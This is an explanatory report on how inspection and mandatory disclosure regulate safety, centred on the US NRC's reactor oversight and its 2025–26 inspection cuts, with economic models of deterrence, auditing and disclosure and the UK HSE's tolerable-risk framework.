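# Inspection and Disclosure as a Route to Safety in Regulated Industries, and Whether They Can Work for AI

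## How inspection and disclosure make an industrial system open to checking

Governments regulate the safety of aviation, mining, food, chemicals and nuclear power partly by forcing companies to let outsiders check them. A regulated company must keep records, admit officials to its sites and report certain facts it might prefer to keep private. Inspection is a check of a site, product or process by a public authority with a legal right of entry. Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish or report information such as violations, test results or accidents. Governments usually combine the two because inspectors use company reports to decide where to look, and the public has little reason to believe those reports unless somebody checks them.

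A regime of inspection and disclosure can require only what somebody is able to check. It therefore provides regulated safety, the level that the rules demand, rather than perfect safety, and some risk remains even in a company that obeys every rule. Lawmakers and researchers now ask whether the same approach could work for AI systems and the companies that build them. The answer depends on how inspection works in the industries that have had it for decades, and on what lets an outsider check a factory or a reactor.

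### The inspection cycle

For a factory that discharges wastewater into a river, the process starts with a standard, such as a permit that limits how much of a given pollutant each litre of discharge may contain. The standard has to be specific enough that two inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. A general duty to protect the river would be too vague. The factory must also sample its own discharge every day, keep the results and log the maintenance of its treatment equipment. An inspector may visit on only two days of the year, so these records provide most of the evidence about the rest of the year.

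A right of entry lets the inspector enter the site and read the company's files. Without it, the authority would see only what the company chose to show. On site, the inspector makes a measurement, perhaps by drawing a fresh sample or by checking the factory's reported figures against the raw readings of its instruments. The inspector then compares the measurement with the standard and writes a finding, which is a judgment on whether the factory complied and, if not, how serious the breach was.

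When inspectors find a violation, regulators mostly want it corrected and save penalties for bad cases. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked at how five other federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, treat small violations. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that all five appeared to concentrate formal enforcement on serious, willful or repeated violations. Most had informal tools for the rest, such as warning letters and verbal warnings.

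Once a finding is published, neighbours, customers, insurers and journalists can read it and use it to judge whether the inspectorate is doing its job. Inspectors also consult it when they decide where to look next.

### Five kinds of check

A visit from an official is one of several common ways to check a company. Nuclear power uses all of them, so all the examples can come from that industry.

Under self-monitoring, a company measures its own performance. US reactor operators, for example, send the NRC performance indicators such as their number of unplanned shutdowns. Self-monitoring is cheap and can continue all year, but it relies on the company to report its own performance accurately.

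A third-party audit is a check against a stated standard by a body that is neither the regulator nor the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, sends teams of senior staff from its member states to review how a plant runs. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs US reactor inspection, gives a plant that hosts such a team a one-time 25% or 50% reduction in the NRC inspections that cover the same areas. The NRC grants this credit even though its inspectors cannot observe the visiting team.

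Government inspectors also have the legal power to enter a site. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go into nuclear plants to check whether valves close and water pumps run, and the operator cannot refuse the visit.

Certification before use requires a regulator to check an activity before it begins. The NRC had to find that the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia met the acceptance criteria in their licences before the operator could run them. A regulator has the most leverage at this point, because a finished reactor earns nothing until it has permission to run. But a certificate only describes a plant's condition at the time it was certified, and that condition can change as the plant ages.

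Incident reporting requires a company to tell the regulator when something goes wrong. Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors screen every event report a plant files and acknowledge each one in an inspection report. Regulators learn from incident reports about failures that nobody had thought to look for, but only after they have happened.

### Checking a plant that no inspector fully understands

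A system is auditable when its records, access and measurements let an outsider determine whether it meets a standard. This requires much less than understanding the system. No inspector understands every pump, relay and weld in a reactor, and the NRC does not expect inspectors to.

Inspection relies on sampling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its inspectors that the programme covers "only small samples" of what a plant does. *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) sets a sample of 12 to 22 cases a year at a site with two reactors, and a budget of 75 to 125 hours, for examining how the operator assessed and managed the risk of maintenance work. Inspectors choose a "smart" sample, weighted towards the equipment whose failure would matter most, rather than a random one. The NRC therefore cannot use the sample to estimate how often the plant gets things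 wrong overall, as it could with a random one. It reasons instead that a company which handles its most significant items properly has effective processes. That seems plausible, but it depends on the ranking of what is significant, and the agency concedes that its rankings do not fully capture the importance of passive components (such as pipes and vessels, which have no moving parts) and may give little insight into external events.

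Instruments provide evidence of what happens when no NRC inspector is watching. Inspectors check the performance indicators an operator reports against samples of raw data from operating logs and maintenance records. If an indicator is found to be based on bad data, the NRC may open a separate inspection of the area the indicator was supposed to measure.

Required documents give the inspector something to compare the plant with. An operator holds a written licensing basis, which sets out the design and conditions on which the NRC granted the licence. The inspector can then ask whether a particular pump matches its specification, a question one engineer can answer. During licensing, the NRC takes up the far larger question of whether the design as a whole is safe.

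The rules also assign duties to particular companies and people, so an inspector who finds a fault knows who should have prevented it. The company that holds the licence is responsible for the plant's safety, and control-room operators must pass regular tests to keep their individual licences. Inspectors watch some of those tests and read some of the examination material and medical records.

Inspectors rely mostly, though, on checks of the management system. Every plant runs a corrective action programme, in which staff log problems, look for causes and record the fixes. The NRC regards these programmes as the main way operators keep their plants safe, so its inspectors take a few of the logged problems and follow each one through. They check whether the engineers found the real cause, whether the repair worked, and whether anyone looked for the same fault elsewhere in the plant. If the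 programme handled those cases well, the inspectors infer that it also handles the many cases they never see. This inference allows a handful of people to oversee a reactor, but it also makes their oversight depend on trust in the company.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC combined these methods in its Reactor Oversight Process, launched in April 2000 to replace a system seen as inconsistent, subjective and opaque. The process divides safety into seven "cornerstones", which range from preventing the events that start accidents to emergency preparedness and security. For each one, the agency uses the operator's performance indicators and its own inspectors' findings.

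At least two resident inspectors work at every plant. They tour it, read the control-room logs, track which equipment is out of service, and do most of the early work after an incident. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. Together they carry out the baseline inspection programme, the minimum that every plant receives however well it performs. The NRC describes the baseline as "indicative and not diagnostic", meaning that inspectors look for signs of trouble and leave root causes to a later, deeper inspection.

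Suppose a backup pump fails to start in a test because maintenance staff skipped a step. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how the NRC handles such a fault. NRC staff ask whether it came from a failure to meet a requirement or standard, and whether the operator could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If both are true, the fault is a "performance deficiency", and staff then decide whether it is more than minor. Minor deficiencies go to the plant's own corrective action programme and normally stay out of the inspection report. More serious ones become findings, which staff colour-code by how much they added to the risk of an accident: green for very low significance, then white, yellow and red.

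The NRC uses the colours to decide how much scrutiny a plant gets next, sorting plants into the columns of a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with nothing worse than green stays in the first column, receives only the baseline inspections and is left to fix its own problems. A white, yellow or red finding, or a performance indicator that crosses its threshold, generally brings a supplemental inspection, in which the NRC examines why performance slipped and whether the operator has dealt with the cause. Worse results move the plant into columns with more scrutiny, and the last column is for unacceptable performance. An operator can therefore predict roughly how much extra scrutiny a poor finding will bring.

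### The cut in inspection hours

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to find ways to improve its inspection programmes, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise reactor oversight to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The first changes took effect on 1 July 2025. Inspectors now aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, whereas they had normally aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. Early in 2026 the agency's five commissioners also loosened the Action Matrix (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). An accumulation of white findings no longer moves a plant from the second column to the third. A white finding that the operator identified itself no longer counts in the matrix, which the NRC hopes will encourage operators to look for problems themselves.

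The proposal King sent to the commissioners on 6 February 2026 went much further. Together with the 2025 changes and a companion security plan, it would cut baseline inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

| Area of inspection | Hours a year, before | Hours a year, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
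| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Corrective action, indicator checks and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Nilsen's CNN article, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, brought the plan to a wider public and, citing an internal document, put the cut at 40%. Officials told her that it would not affect the inspectors stationed at the plants. King did keep two of these resident inspectors at every plant, but the procedures they carry out lost a net 232 hours a year. Residents would spend part of that time helping with engineering inspections (40 to 80 hours) and with other work that regional specialists used to do (about 60 hours), and the rest would be held in reserve.

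King's main argument was that the plants had improved while the inspection load had barely changed. Events that the NRC classes as possible precursors of a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years, despite a slight rise towards the end of the period. There have been about 70% fewer findings worse than green a year, on average, since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014. Baseline inspection hours fell only from 2,165 to 2,012. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver found this argument persuasive and added that equipment installed after the Fukushima accident had lowered the risk further. Jeremy Groom, who heads the NRC's reactor office, told staff in an internal video that inspections in fields such as security and radiation protection "don't yield a lot of safety benefit", because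 operators now manage those fields well.

The figures are good evidence that the plants run better than they did. They are much weaker evidence that the plants need less inspection, because they all come from years in which the NRC inspected each site for around 2,000 hours or more. King grants that the trends do not give an exact number of hours. Counts of findings are even less reliable, since they depend on who is looking. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then recovered. The swing was much larger for faults that NRC inspectors had to discover than for faults revealed by equipment problems. King gave green findings less weight for reasons like these, yet the staff still used them to choose which procedures to trim. A procedure that produces few findings may be unnecessary, but it may also be helping to prevent the faults it checks for.

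Two commissioners voted for most of the plan but raised related concerns. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called the comparison of hours somewhat misleading because the baseline had risen to nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. He also noted that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had faulted the NRC for attending to new licences at the expense of plants already running, and he cited the corroded reactor head found at Davis-Besse in 2002 as a sign that individual operators can lapse even in a mature industry. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, explained why a low yield of findings is especially misleading for engineering inspections. Inspectors try to establish how close equipment is to failing, so most of what they find is of very low significance, and the benefit appears only when an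 accident begins and the equipment has to work. He also worried about overextending the resident inspectors.

Critics outside the Commission disagreed about how much the number of inspection hours matters. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed Nilsen to Fukushima, where the Japanese government had in effect let the operator police itself. Stephen Burns, another former chair, did not object to a reduction as such but wanted the NRC to evaluate its effects carefully. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had caught significant problems the plants had missed, but did not expect the cut to cause a major accident.

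The Commission adopted the plan on 25 March 2026 with changes listed in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The staff had wanted to abolish the separate team inspection of each plant's corrective action programme. The commissioners kept it, but every three years instead of every two, and with two inspectors instead of four. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright valued the "fresh perspective" of people who do not work at the site. The Commission cut engineering inspection further than the staff had proposed, making the new 175-hour inspection triennial instead of annual, although Crowell and Marzano had both asked to keep it annual until a review. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, engineering inspection drops to about 58 hours a year, and the surviving team inspection adds back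 35. If nothing else changed, the adopted version removes about 82 more hours a year than the staff proposed, which makes the cut about 42%. The NRC's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, still gives 38%.

The Commission also raised the threshold for a finding, which reduces disclosure as well as inspection. Under the criteria that King proposed, a fault generally has to have had some actual impact to count as more than minor. A fault that reduces a safety system's margin but leaves the system operable is now minor. The operator must still correct it, but it will no longer appear publicly as a green finding. The new screening rules took effect on 18 May 2026. King listed a possible loss of outside confidence among the drawbacks, and a formal objection to the new threshold from within the NRC's staff remains unpublished. Crowell pointed out that some unknown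 share of faults will now appear only in the plants' own corrective action programmes, so the NRC depends more heavily on those programmes while sending smaller teams to check them less often.

Security inspection is also moving closer to supervised self-monitoring. The NRC has tested guards at nuclear plants with mock attacks since 1991, and every three years since the attacks of September 2001, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After the current three-year cycle, plant operators will run these exercises and the NRC will watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected to the loss of an independent test.

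The revised baseline programme has been in force since 1 July 2026. Crowell told senators in May that the NRC, which runs the programme, had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). In a letter dated 18 September, senators questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Further changes to the process will not normally need a Commission vote, and Morgan Lewis notes that staff may announce them in memos that the NRC does not always release.

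The NRC plans to assess the results by December 2028, and the Commission has said it could adjust the programme again if safety performance declines significantly. The higher threshold will reduce the number of green findings even if nothing changes inside the plants, so the assessors will lack a measure that King had. They will have to judge mainly by shutdowns, precursor events and the operators' own records.

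## What theory predicts about inspectors, auditors and publicity

Whether US reactor operators will run their plants as carefully with fewer inspections depends partly on how companies respond to the risk of getting caught. Economists have modelled that response since the 1960s, mostly by assuming that a company obeys a rule when obeying is cheaper than breaking it, though not all managers are so calculating. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms obey any rule, 5% try to evade it, and the other 75% comply as long as they think the authorities will catch the 5%. Those figures were not based on systematic research, according to *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*. The economists' assumption is still a useful starting point, because it makes it possible to work out how large penalties, or how frequent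 inspections, would have to be if no company complied out of goodwill.

### The deterrence condition

Deterrence is better conduct caused by the expected cost of being caught, and it can improve firms that no inspector ever visits. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the version for a regulated firm, which complies when

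p × F ≥ c

where p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, F is the fine and c is the cost of complying.

Suppose that treating its wastewater properly costs a factory $100,000 a year, and that an inspector has a 5% chance of visiting in any year. If the inspector never misses a violation, the fine has to be at least $2 million, twenty times what the factory saves by cheating. If a visit exposes the violation only 60% of the time, the chance of being caught falls to 3% and the fine has to be about $3.3 million. Inspectorates can miss a great deal. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that of the sites officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits, a status they kept until someone showed otherwise, only 3% really were.

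The formula also assumes that the firm is neutral about risk, meaning it treats a 5% chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000. Becker concluded that a government facing such firms should inspect very rarely and impose enormous fines, because inspectors are expensive and fines cost society almost nothing. The same holds for firms that dislike risk. The chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty only if offenders like risk, and Becker thought the crime statistics of his day suggested that they did.

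In practice fines have ceilings. Statutes often set one, judges may be reluctant to impose ruinous penalties for a single breach, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Some large corporations have put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets, which lowers the ceiling further. If the most a regulator can impose is $500,000, a 5% chance of detection makes the expected fine $25,000. If firms' compliance costs are spread evenly between zero and $200,000, one firm in eight will comply. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 20% to get half of them to comply.

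Publicity is a way round the ceiling. If publishing a violation costs the firm R in lost customers, dearer insurance or trouble with its neighbours, the condition becomes

p × (F + R) ≥ c

and the factory facing a $500,000 fine and a 5% chance of detection will comply if R is at least $1.5 million. The regulator does not control R, however. It depends on whether anyone who deals with the firm reads the news and cares, and it may be small. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that designation as a "high priority violator" of US air pollution law cost the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, and suggested that damage to its local reputation might explain the cost.

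Heyes notes in his survey that once a firm has decided to break a limit, only the rate at which the penalty rises with the size of the violation affects how far it goes. A flat fine of $500,000 gives it no reason to exceed the limit by a little instead of a lot. A firm can also spend money to avoid detection, for instance by building clean dummy sections into a plant so that an inspector who samples at random is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections make such concealment more worthwhile, while more thorough inspections make it less so. Under some conditions, extra visits can increase pollution. He therefore favoured fewer and more thorough inspections than the basic formula suggests.

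### Why firms comply when fines are small

Most American firms complied with environmental law most of the time, although the deterrence condition implies that many should have ignored it. In an average year, Connecticut officials recorded about 800 violations and imposed penalties for 21 of them. The average penalty was $221, which works out to less than $6 for each known violation.

The economist Winston Harrington proposed an answer in 1988. A regulator can sort firms by their record, inspecting past violators more often and fining them more heavily, so that a firm caught violating the rules loses its good standing as well as having to pay the fine. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set specific inspection probabilities and fines for such a scheme. In the lenient group, a firm faces a 20% chance of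 inspection each period and a fine of $50. If an inspector catches it in violation, it moves to the strict group, where the chance of inspection is 50% and the fine is $300. A firm that passes an inspection there has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group.

Compliance costs $200 a period. The expected fine in the strict group is only $150, so a firm that looked one period ahead would violate even there. But a firm that complies also has a 45% chance (50% × 90%) of escaping to the lenient group. It therefore complies in the strict group when

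p₂ × F₂ + d × p₂ × u × V ≥ c

where p₂ and F₂ are the strict group's inspection chance and fine, u is the chance of return after a clean inspection, V is what the firm saves in future by being in the lenient group, and d is the weight it gives to costs one period later. With d at 0.9, V works out at about $277 and the chance of escape is worth about $112. Added to the expected fine of $150, that comes to $262, more than the $200 cost of compliance. Cason and Gangadharan's formulas give these totals for all present and future costs:

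| Firm's policy | Total cost, starting in lenient group | Total cost, starting in strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Comply only in strict group | $599 | $877 |
| Never comply | $1,000 | $1,500 |

The cheapest policy for a firm is to cheat while in the lenient group and comply while in the strict one. A firm that does this complies about 31% of the time, although no single fine in the scheme would be enough to make it comply. The scheme depends on letting firms return to the lenient group after a clean inspection. If the chance of return drops from 90% to 10%, complying in the strict group costs $1,737 in total, compared with $1,500 for never complying, so the firm stops complying altogether.

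Cason and Gangadharan tested several versions of the scheme on 114 students. In the version above, a perfectly calculating player would never comply in the lenient group and always comply in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% of the time in the strict one. The difference was in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted, as it would be if people usually, but not always, chose the more profitable option.

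Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that his result may not hold when the regulator is uncertain about those costs. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argued that a regulator with a tight budget who wants the fewest violations should not necessarily be harsher on one more violation by a frequent violator than on one by a firm that rarely offends. Even so, escalation seems to matter a lot in US air pollution enforcement. Blundell and colleagues (2020) simulated what would happen if penalties stopped rising for repeat offenders. Pollution damages would go up by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or regulators would have to impose 519% more in fines to hold damages constant. These figures come from a model fitted to plants' past behaviour, since no regulator removed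 the escalation. The NRC's Action Matrix has the same basic escalating structure.

Heyes and Rickman offered a rival explanation in *Regulatory dealing* (1999). Suppose a firm has two plants, compliance costs 15 at each, and the maximum fine is 10 per plant. A regulator who punishes every violation gets no compliance. If the regulator instead offers to overlook violations at one plant in return for compliance at the other, the firm will accept, because paying 15 is better than paying two fines of 10. An outsider would see a regulator ignoring known violations. In both explanations, firms comply in return for leniency, so private lawsuits against every known violator could reduce compliance.

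### When to announce a check

A regulator also has to decide how much to tell firms about where inspectors will look. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked this out for police on a road and applied it to school examinations. The same reasoning fits a factory with N rules to obey and an inspector who has time to check n of them. If the factory does not know which ones, it obeys every rule when

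(n ÷ N) × F ≥ c

and otherwise obeys none. If it does know, it obeys the n rules on the list, provided that F is at least c, and ignores the others.

Suppose a factory faces 100 rules, each costing $1,000 to obey, and the regulator has time to check five. If the fine is $30,000 and the factory doesn't know which rules will be checked, the expected fine for breaking each rule is $1,500, so it obeys all 100. If the regulator announced the five, the factory would obey only those. With a fine of $10,000, the expected fine under secrecy is only $500, so the factory obeys none of the rules, and the regulator does better to announce the list and get five obeyed. Unpredictable checks are therefore better when the fine is large enough to make the factory obey every rule, and announced checks are better when it is not. Lazear concluded that schools should tell pupils exactly what the test requires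 when learning is hard for them, and can be vaguer with abler pupils.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate their effort now and then on an arbitrary group. The same can apply to a regulator that can make only 50 visits to 1,000 factories, if it takes a 10% chance of inspection to deter a factory from breaking the rules. Spreading the visits evenly gives each factory a 5% chance and deters none of them. Announcing that all 50 visits will go to a particular 500 factories raises the chance for those factories to 10%, which deters them.

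Both results assume that firms know the true odds and can switch compliance on and off. Announcing an inspection does little harm if the inspector is checking something permanent, such as the thickness of a pressure vessel, but it makes the inspection a poor check on anything a manager can change overnight, such as whether a filter is running. Researchers have tested this prediction on air monitors that operate on published days.

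### When silence signals the worst

A firm with a good safety record has its own reason to publish it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, working independently in the same year, showed how far that reason can go. Imagine four food plants whose products would sell for $100, $80, $60 and $40 a case if buyers knew how safe each one was. Buyers who know nothing will pay the average, $70. The best plant publishes its test results and gets $100. Buyers now infer that the silent plants are worth $60 on average, so the $80 plant publishes as well. The average falls to $50, the $60 plant publishes, and only the worst is left. Buyers pay it $40 whether it speaks or not. A plant whose product is worth v publishes when

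v > the average value of the plants that stay silent

and some silent plant always meets that condition until only the worst remains.

Grossman showed that the argument works even for a monopolist. If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. This reasoning implies that mandatory disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

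The argument depends on conditions that safety information often fails to meet. Buyers must be able to verify a claim with almost no effort or expense. They can do this with a diamond's weight but not with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, and "our plant is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Inspectors and auditors help by replacing the vague claim with a measurement that buyers can trust. The people who receive the information must also be the ones at risk, or at least care about them. A factory's customers may live far away and pay the same price whatever it emits.

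Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two further assumptions, that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the firm has the information. The second is easy to break. Suppose that half of all plants are good, worth $100 a case, and half bad, worth $40, and that one plant in five has never run the tests. Good plants with results publish them. The silent group then consists of untested plants (20% of the total, worth $70 on average) and bad plants that know they are bad (40% of the total). Buyers will pay a silent plant

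(20% × $70 + 40% × $40) ÷ 60% = $50

so a bad plant gains $10 a case by passing for an ignorant one.

A simple duty to publish results can make this worse, as lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management show. In their example, a plant that tests and must publish gets either $100 or $40, for an average of $70. An untested plant also gets $70, so no plant has a reason to pay for the test. A disclosure law therefore needs to require testing as well as publication.

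Firms can also have good reason to stay silent when testing is universal and disclosure is free. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes firms that stay quiet because they are unsure what their audience wants to hear. *Strategic information disclosure* (2011) describes a market where better-informed customers compare products more closely, which can push prices down so far that even the better firm prefers to say nothing.

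Firms have even less reason to report their own violations to a regulator, but the regulator can encourage them by reducing the fine for violations they report. Heyes describes an argument by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a factory facing a 5% chance of a $2 million fine should be as willing to report itself and pay $100,000 for certain as to risk the larger fine. Deterrence stays the same, and the regulator no longer has to find that violation. The discount has to be large, because heavy fines for reported violations lead firms to hide them and leave them uncorrected. The NRC followed similar logic when it stopped counting white findings that operators had identified themselves.

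### The auditor paid by the company

A regulator with too few inspectors can require companies to hire third-party auditors, but the audited company then usually chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Becker's reasoning applies to the auditor too. Let B be the profit the auditor loses if an unfavourable report drives the client away, q the chance of a backcheck (a second, independent measurement made to test whether the auditor reported truthfully) and P the penalty for a false report. Honesty pays only if

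q × P > B

If a client brings in $5,000 of profit a year and would otherwise have stayed for four years, B is $20,000. With backchecks on one report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200,000. If no reports are backchecked, q is zero and no penalty is large enough.

This assumes backchecks are always right. Emissions vary from day to day, so a second measurement can differ from an honest first one. If backchecks expose 80% of false reports but also wrongly reject 10% of true ones, the incentive to be honest depends on the difference between those rates, and the penalty has to rise to about $286,000. The client may also offer a bribe. If a failed audit would cost the client $50,000, it can pay the auditor up to that amount, and the penalty would then have to exceed $700,000 even if backchecks were always right.

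Few audit firms could pay such sums, so the heaviest practical penalty is often the loss of a licence. For an auditor with 20 clients like this one, a licence is worth $400,000. A 10% chance of losing that much outweighs the $20,000 gained by lying for one awkward client. But it would not deter lying if all 20 clients would leave an honest auditor, because honesty would then also lose the auditor $400,000. This is quite plausible, since clients who need only a pass certificate to satisfy the regulator will tend to look for the least demanding auditor. The regulator can instead reduce B by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. Economists have tested reforms of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat.

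### Regulating management when nobody can specify a safe design

All these conditions assume that an inspector or auditor can recognize a violation. For a new or complicated process, the regulator may not be able to write a standard that defines one. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment, which works if firms are similar enough to need the same equipment. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, which works if the regulator can measure it. A management-based rule requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it, which suits cases where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

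Coglianese and Lazer drew their cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. In a cannery, for example, managers would identify the steps at which bacteria could survive, set a minimum cooking temperature for each and log the readings. An inspector can check the logs without knowing how to design a cannery. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe government in this role as a "meta-regulator" that supervises how a firm regulates itself. They contrast this with treating the firm as a "black box" that merely reacts to penalties. The NRC supervises reactors in much the same way when it relies on their corrective action programmes.

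A simple way to see the limit of the approach is to write

share of hazards controlled = share the plan covers × share of the plan that staff follow

If a plan covers 80% of the hazards and staff carry out 90% of it, the firm controls 72% of the hazards. Inspectors who compare the logs with the plan can raise that to 80% at most. To raise it further, they have to judge the plan itself, and the firm usually knows more about that than they do. The approach therefore depends on the firm's knowledge of its own hazards and its willingness to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the approach deserved more attention, but did not expect its results to be large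 or reliable enough to make it the main means of environmental protection.

### Power's objection

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a more general problem with the spread of auditing through British public life. He argued that organisations had increasingly recast their work in forms an auditor could check, and that the public expected more from audits than they could deliver. At the extreme, auditors check paperwork produced only for the audit. For example, a hospital can show a dated and signed form for every complaint without treating its patients any better.

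Power did not put this as a formula, but the deterrence condition can express it. Suppose that a real safety system costs a firm $500,000 a year and a convincing set of documents costs $50,000. An auditor comes every year without fail and has a chance s of telling the two apart. The firm builds the real system only if

s × (F + R) ≥ $450,000

If s is 10%, the fine and the reputational loss must total at least $4.5 million. Auditing the same documents more often will not help much, because they will be in order each time. The auditor has to get better at finding problems the documents don't show.

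In The Independent in 1994, Power accepted that organisations needed strict and often very demanding outside checks to hold back fraud and waste, but he complained that a narrow kind of audit was displacing more local and face-to-face forms of accountability. Josephine Maltby of the University of York rejected his diagnosis in a paper called *There is no such thing as audit society*, while acknowledging how widely his terms had caught on. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) described how keeping an audit trail trains people to go on producing auditable accounts, which helps explain why audits keep spreading despite the criticism. But he had also come to view auditing more favourably, holding that it does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may add to them.

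The best reply to Power's original objection is that a record can lead an inspector to something they can test directly. A log entry that reports a repaired pump gives the inspector a particular pump to test, and if somebody invented the repair, the entry is evidence against them. Power's criticism is strongest for audits that only compare documents, and much weaker where the auditor takes a fresh sample or starts the pump.

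## Why regulated safety is not perfect safety

A plant can obey every safety rule and still kill people. An inspector who tests a pump and finds that it runs has shown only that the plant follows the rule about pumps. The harm that remains in a regulated industry comes from risks that regulators accept on purpose, companies that break the rules, and hazards that rule-makers did not foresee.

Inspection directly reduces only the harm from rule-breaking. Suppose an industry kills 40 people a year, 25 through violations, 10 through risks that the rules allow and 5 through hazards nobody has thought of. A perfect inspectorate would reduce the total to 15. Those 15 deaths come from residual risk, the risk that remains when a system complies with every applicable rule. Preventing the 10 deaths from permitted risks would take stricter rules, and preventing the other 5 would take someone to discover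 the hazards. That might be an inspector reading an odd incident report, but it might equally be an engineer or an accident investigator.

Real deaths are harder to classify because investigators can usually find a broken rule after a disaster, whether or not obeying it would have saved anyone.

### How regulators choose an acceptable level

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has been unusually open about the risk it accepts. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and thought they should be based on public opinion. The fullest account is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which HSE still publishes as a description of how its inspectors evaluate risks.

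HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE calls a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask companies to reduce it further. Between these levels, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English judges set this test in 1949 after a miner died in an underground roadway.

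Suppose that 50 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year, and that a machine guard would cut it to 1 in 50,000 for the next 20 years. The guard would prevent

50 × 20 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) = 0.08 deaths

In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so the guard's benefit is £80,000. The company can refuse to buy the guard only if it costs grossly more than that, so it clearly has to buy it at £60,000 and probably at £100,000. At £2 million it can refuse, and the workers continue to face the higher risk with the regulator's consent.

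Inspectors seldom need to do this calculation. HSE expects a company to start with recognised good practice, whatever the estimated risk, and considers this enough in most cases. An inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, but would have to estimate a risk of 1 in 50,000. The outer limits rarely matter either. In 1999–2000 the death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of what the limit for workers would allow.

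The accepted level of risk also depends on the cost of avoiding it. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death there exceeds 10 in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses is cheap compared with making an existing site safer. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, HSE proposed a limit of once in 5,000 years. That limit came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

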